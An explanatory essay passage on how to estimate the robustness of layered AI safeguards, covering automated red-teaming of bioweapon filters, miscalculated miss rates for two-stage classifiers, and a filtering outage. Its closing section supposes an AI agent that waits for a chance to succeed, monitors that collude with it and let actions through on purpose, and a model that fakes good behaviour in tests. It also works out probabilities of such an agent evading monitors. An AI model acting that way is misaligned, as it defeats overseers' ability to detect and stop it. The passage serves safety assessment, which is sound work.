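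Automation can make an estimate based on human effort obsolete. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Across eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 cases. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. An assessor who had measured only the human effort would have greatly overestimated how long the filters could resist an attacker with similar tools.

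Figures for whole stacks of safeguards are harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in building systems with several effective layers, but says attackers still succeed at a high rate and worst-case robustness has improved slowly. *CivicShield* multiplies the miss rates of its seven layers, and justifies this partly on the grounds that the layers draw on five different fields, including aviation safety and cryptography. The origins of the designers' ideas don't show whether one message can get past all seven layers.

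A two-stage system is not always a 1-out-of-2 system. In Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a lightweight probe screens every exchange and forwards suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. This design saves compute and reduces false alarms, and the probe can be set to forward anything slightly doubtful. However, a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the probe misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the classifier misses 1% of those it receives, almost 2% get through. An assessor who multiplied the two miss rates would get 0.01%, which is about 200 times too low.

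A calculation for several layers also applies only where all of them are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. In that report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in words, as "low", up from "very low". Developers don't yet agree on what to count. Anthropic noted in 2026 that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, so two developers could report different breach rates for the same results.

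### When the monitored model is the adversary

The attacker could also be the AI agent that the safeguards are monitoring. Yang's threat model allows for this by treating the agent as already compromised, though the agent in his tests did not adapt to the monitors. An agent with harmful aims could wait for a situation where it expected to succeed, so a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do then.

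Two monitors built on the same model as the agent are a particular concern because they might share the agent's aims and let an action through on purpose, whereas ordinary filters miss the same cases by mistake. The monitors' joint miss rate on ordinary errors would not predict how often they do this.

Clymer and colleagues' safety case depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. They argue that a model is unlikely to have hidden aims that helping novices would serve, and that the models of the time couldn't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. The first argument applies only to misuse by people, and the second must be rechecked for each new model.

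Developers can shut down an agent after detecting a single attempt, which they cannot do to an anonymous attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of getting past both monitors, and the developers investigate every blocked action and stop the agent after the first blocked attempt. Its overall chance of success is then 0.2%, however long it would otherwise have kept trying. If they recognise only one in a hundred blocked attempts as an attack, the chance rises to 17%. If 1,000 copies of the agent each make an independent attempt before anyone can react, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%.
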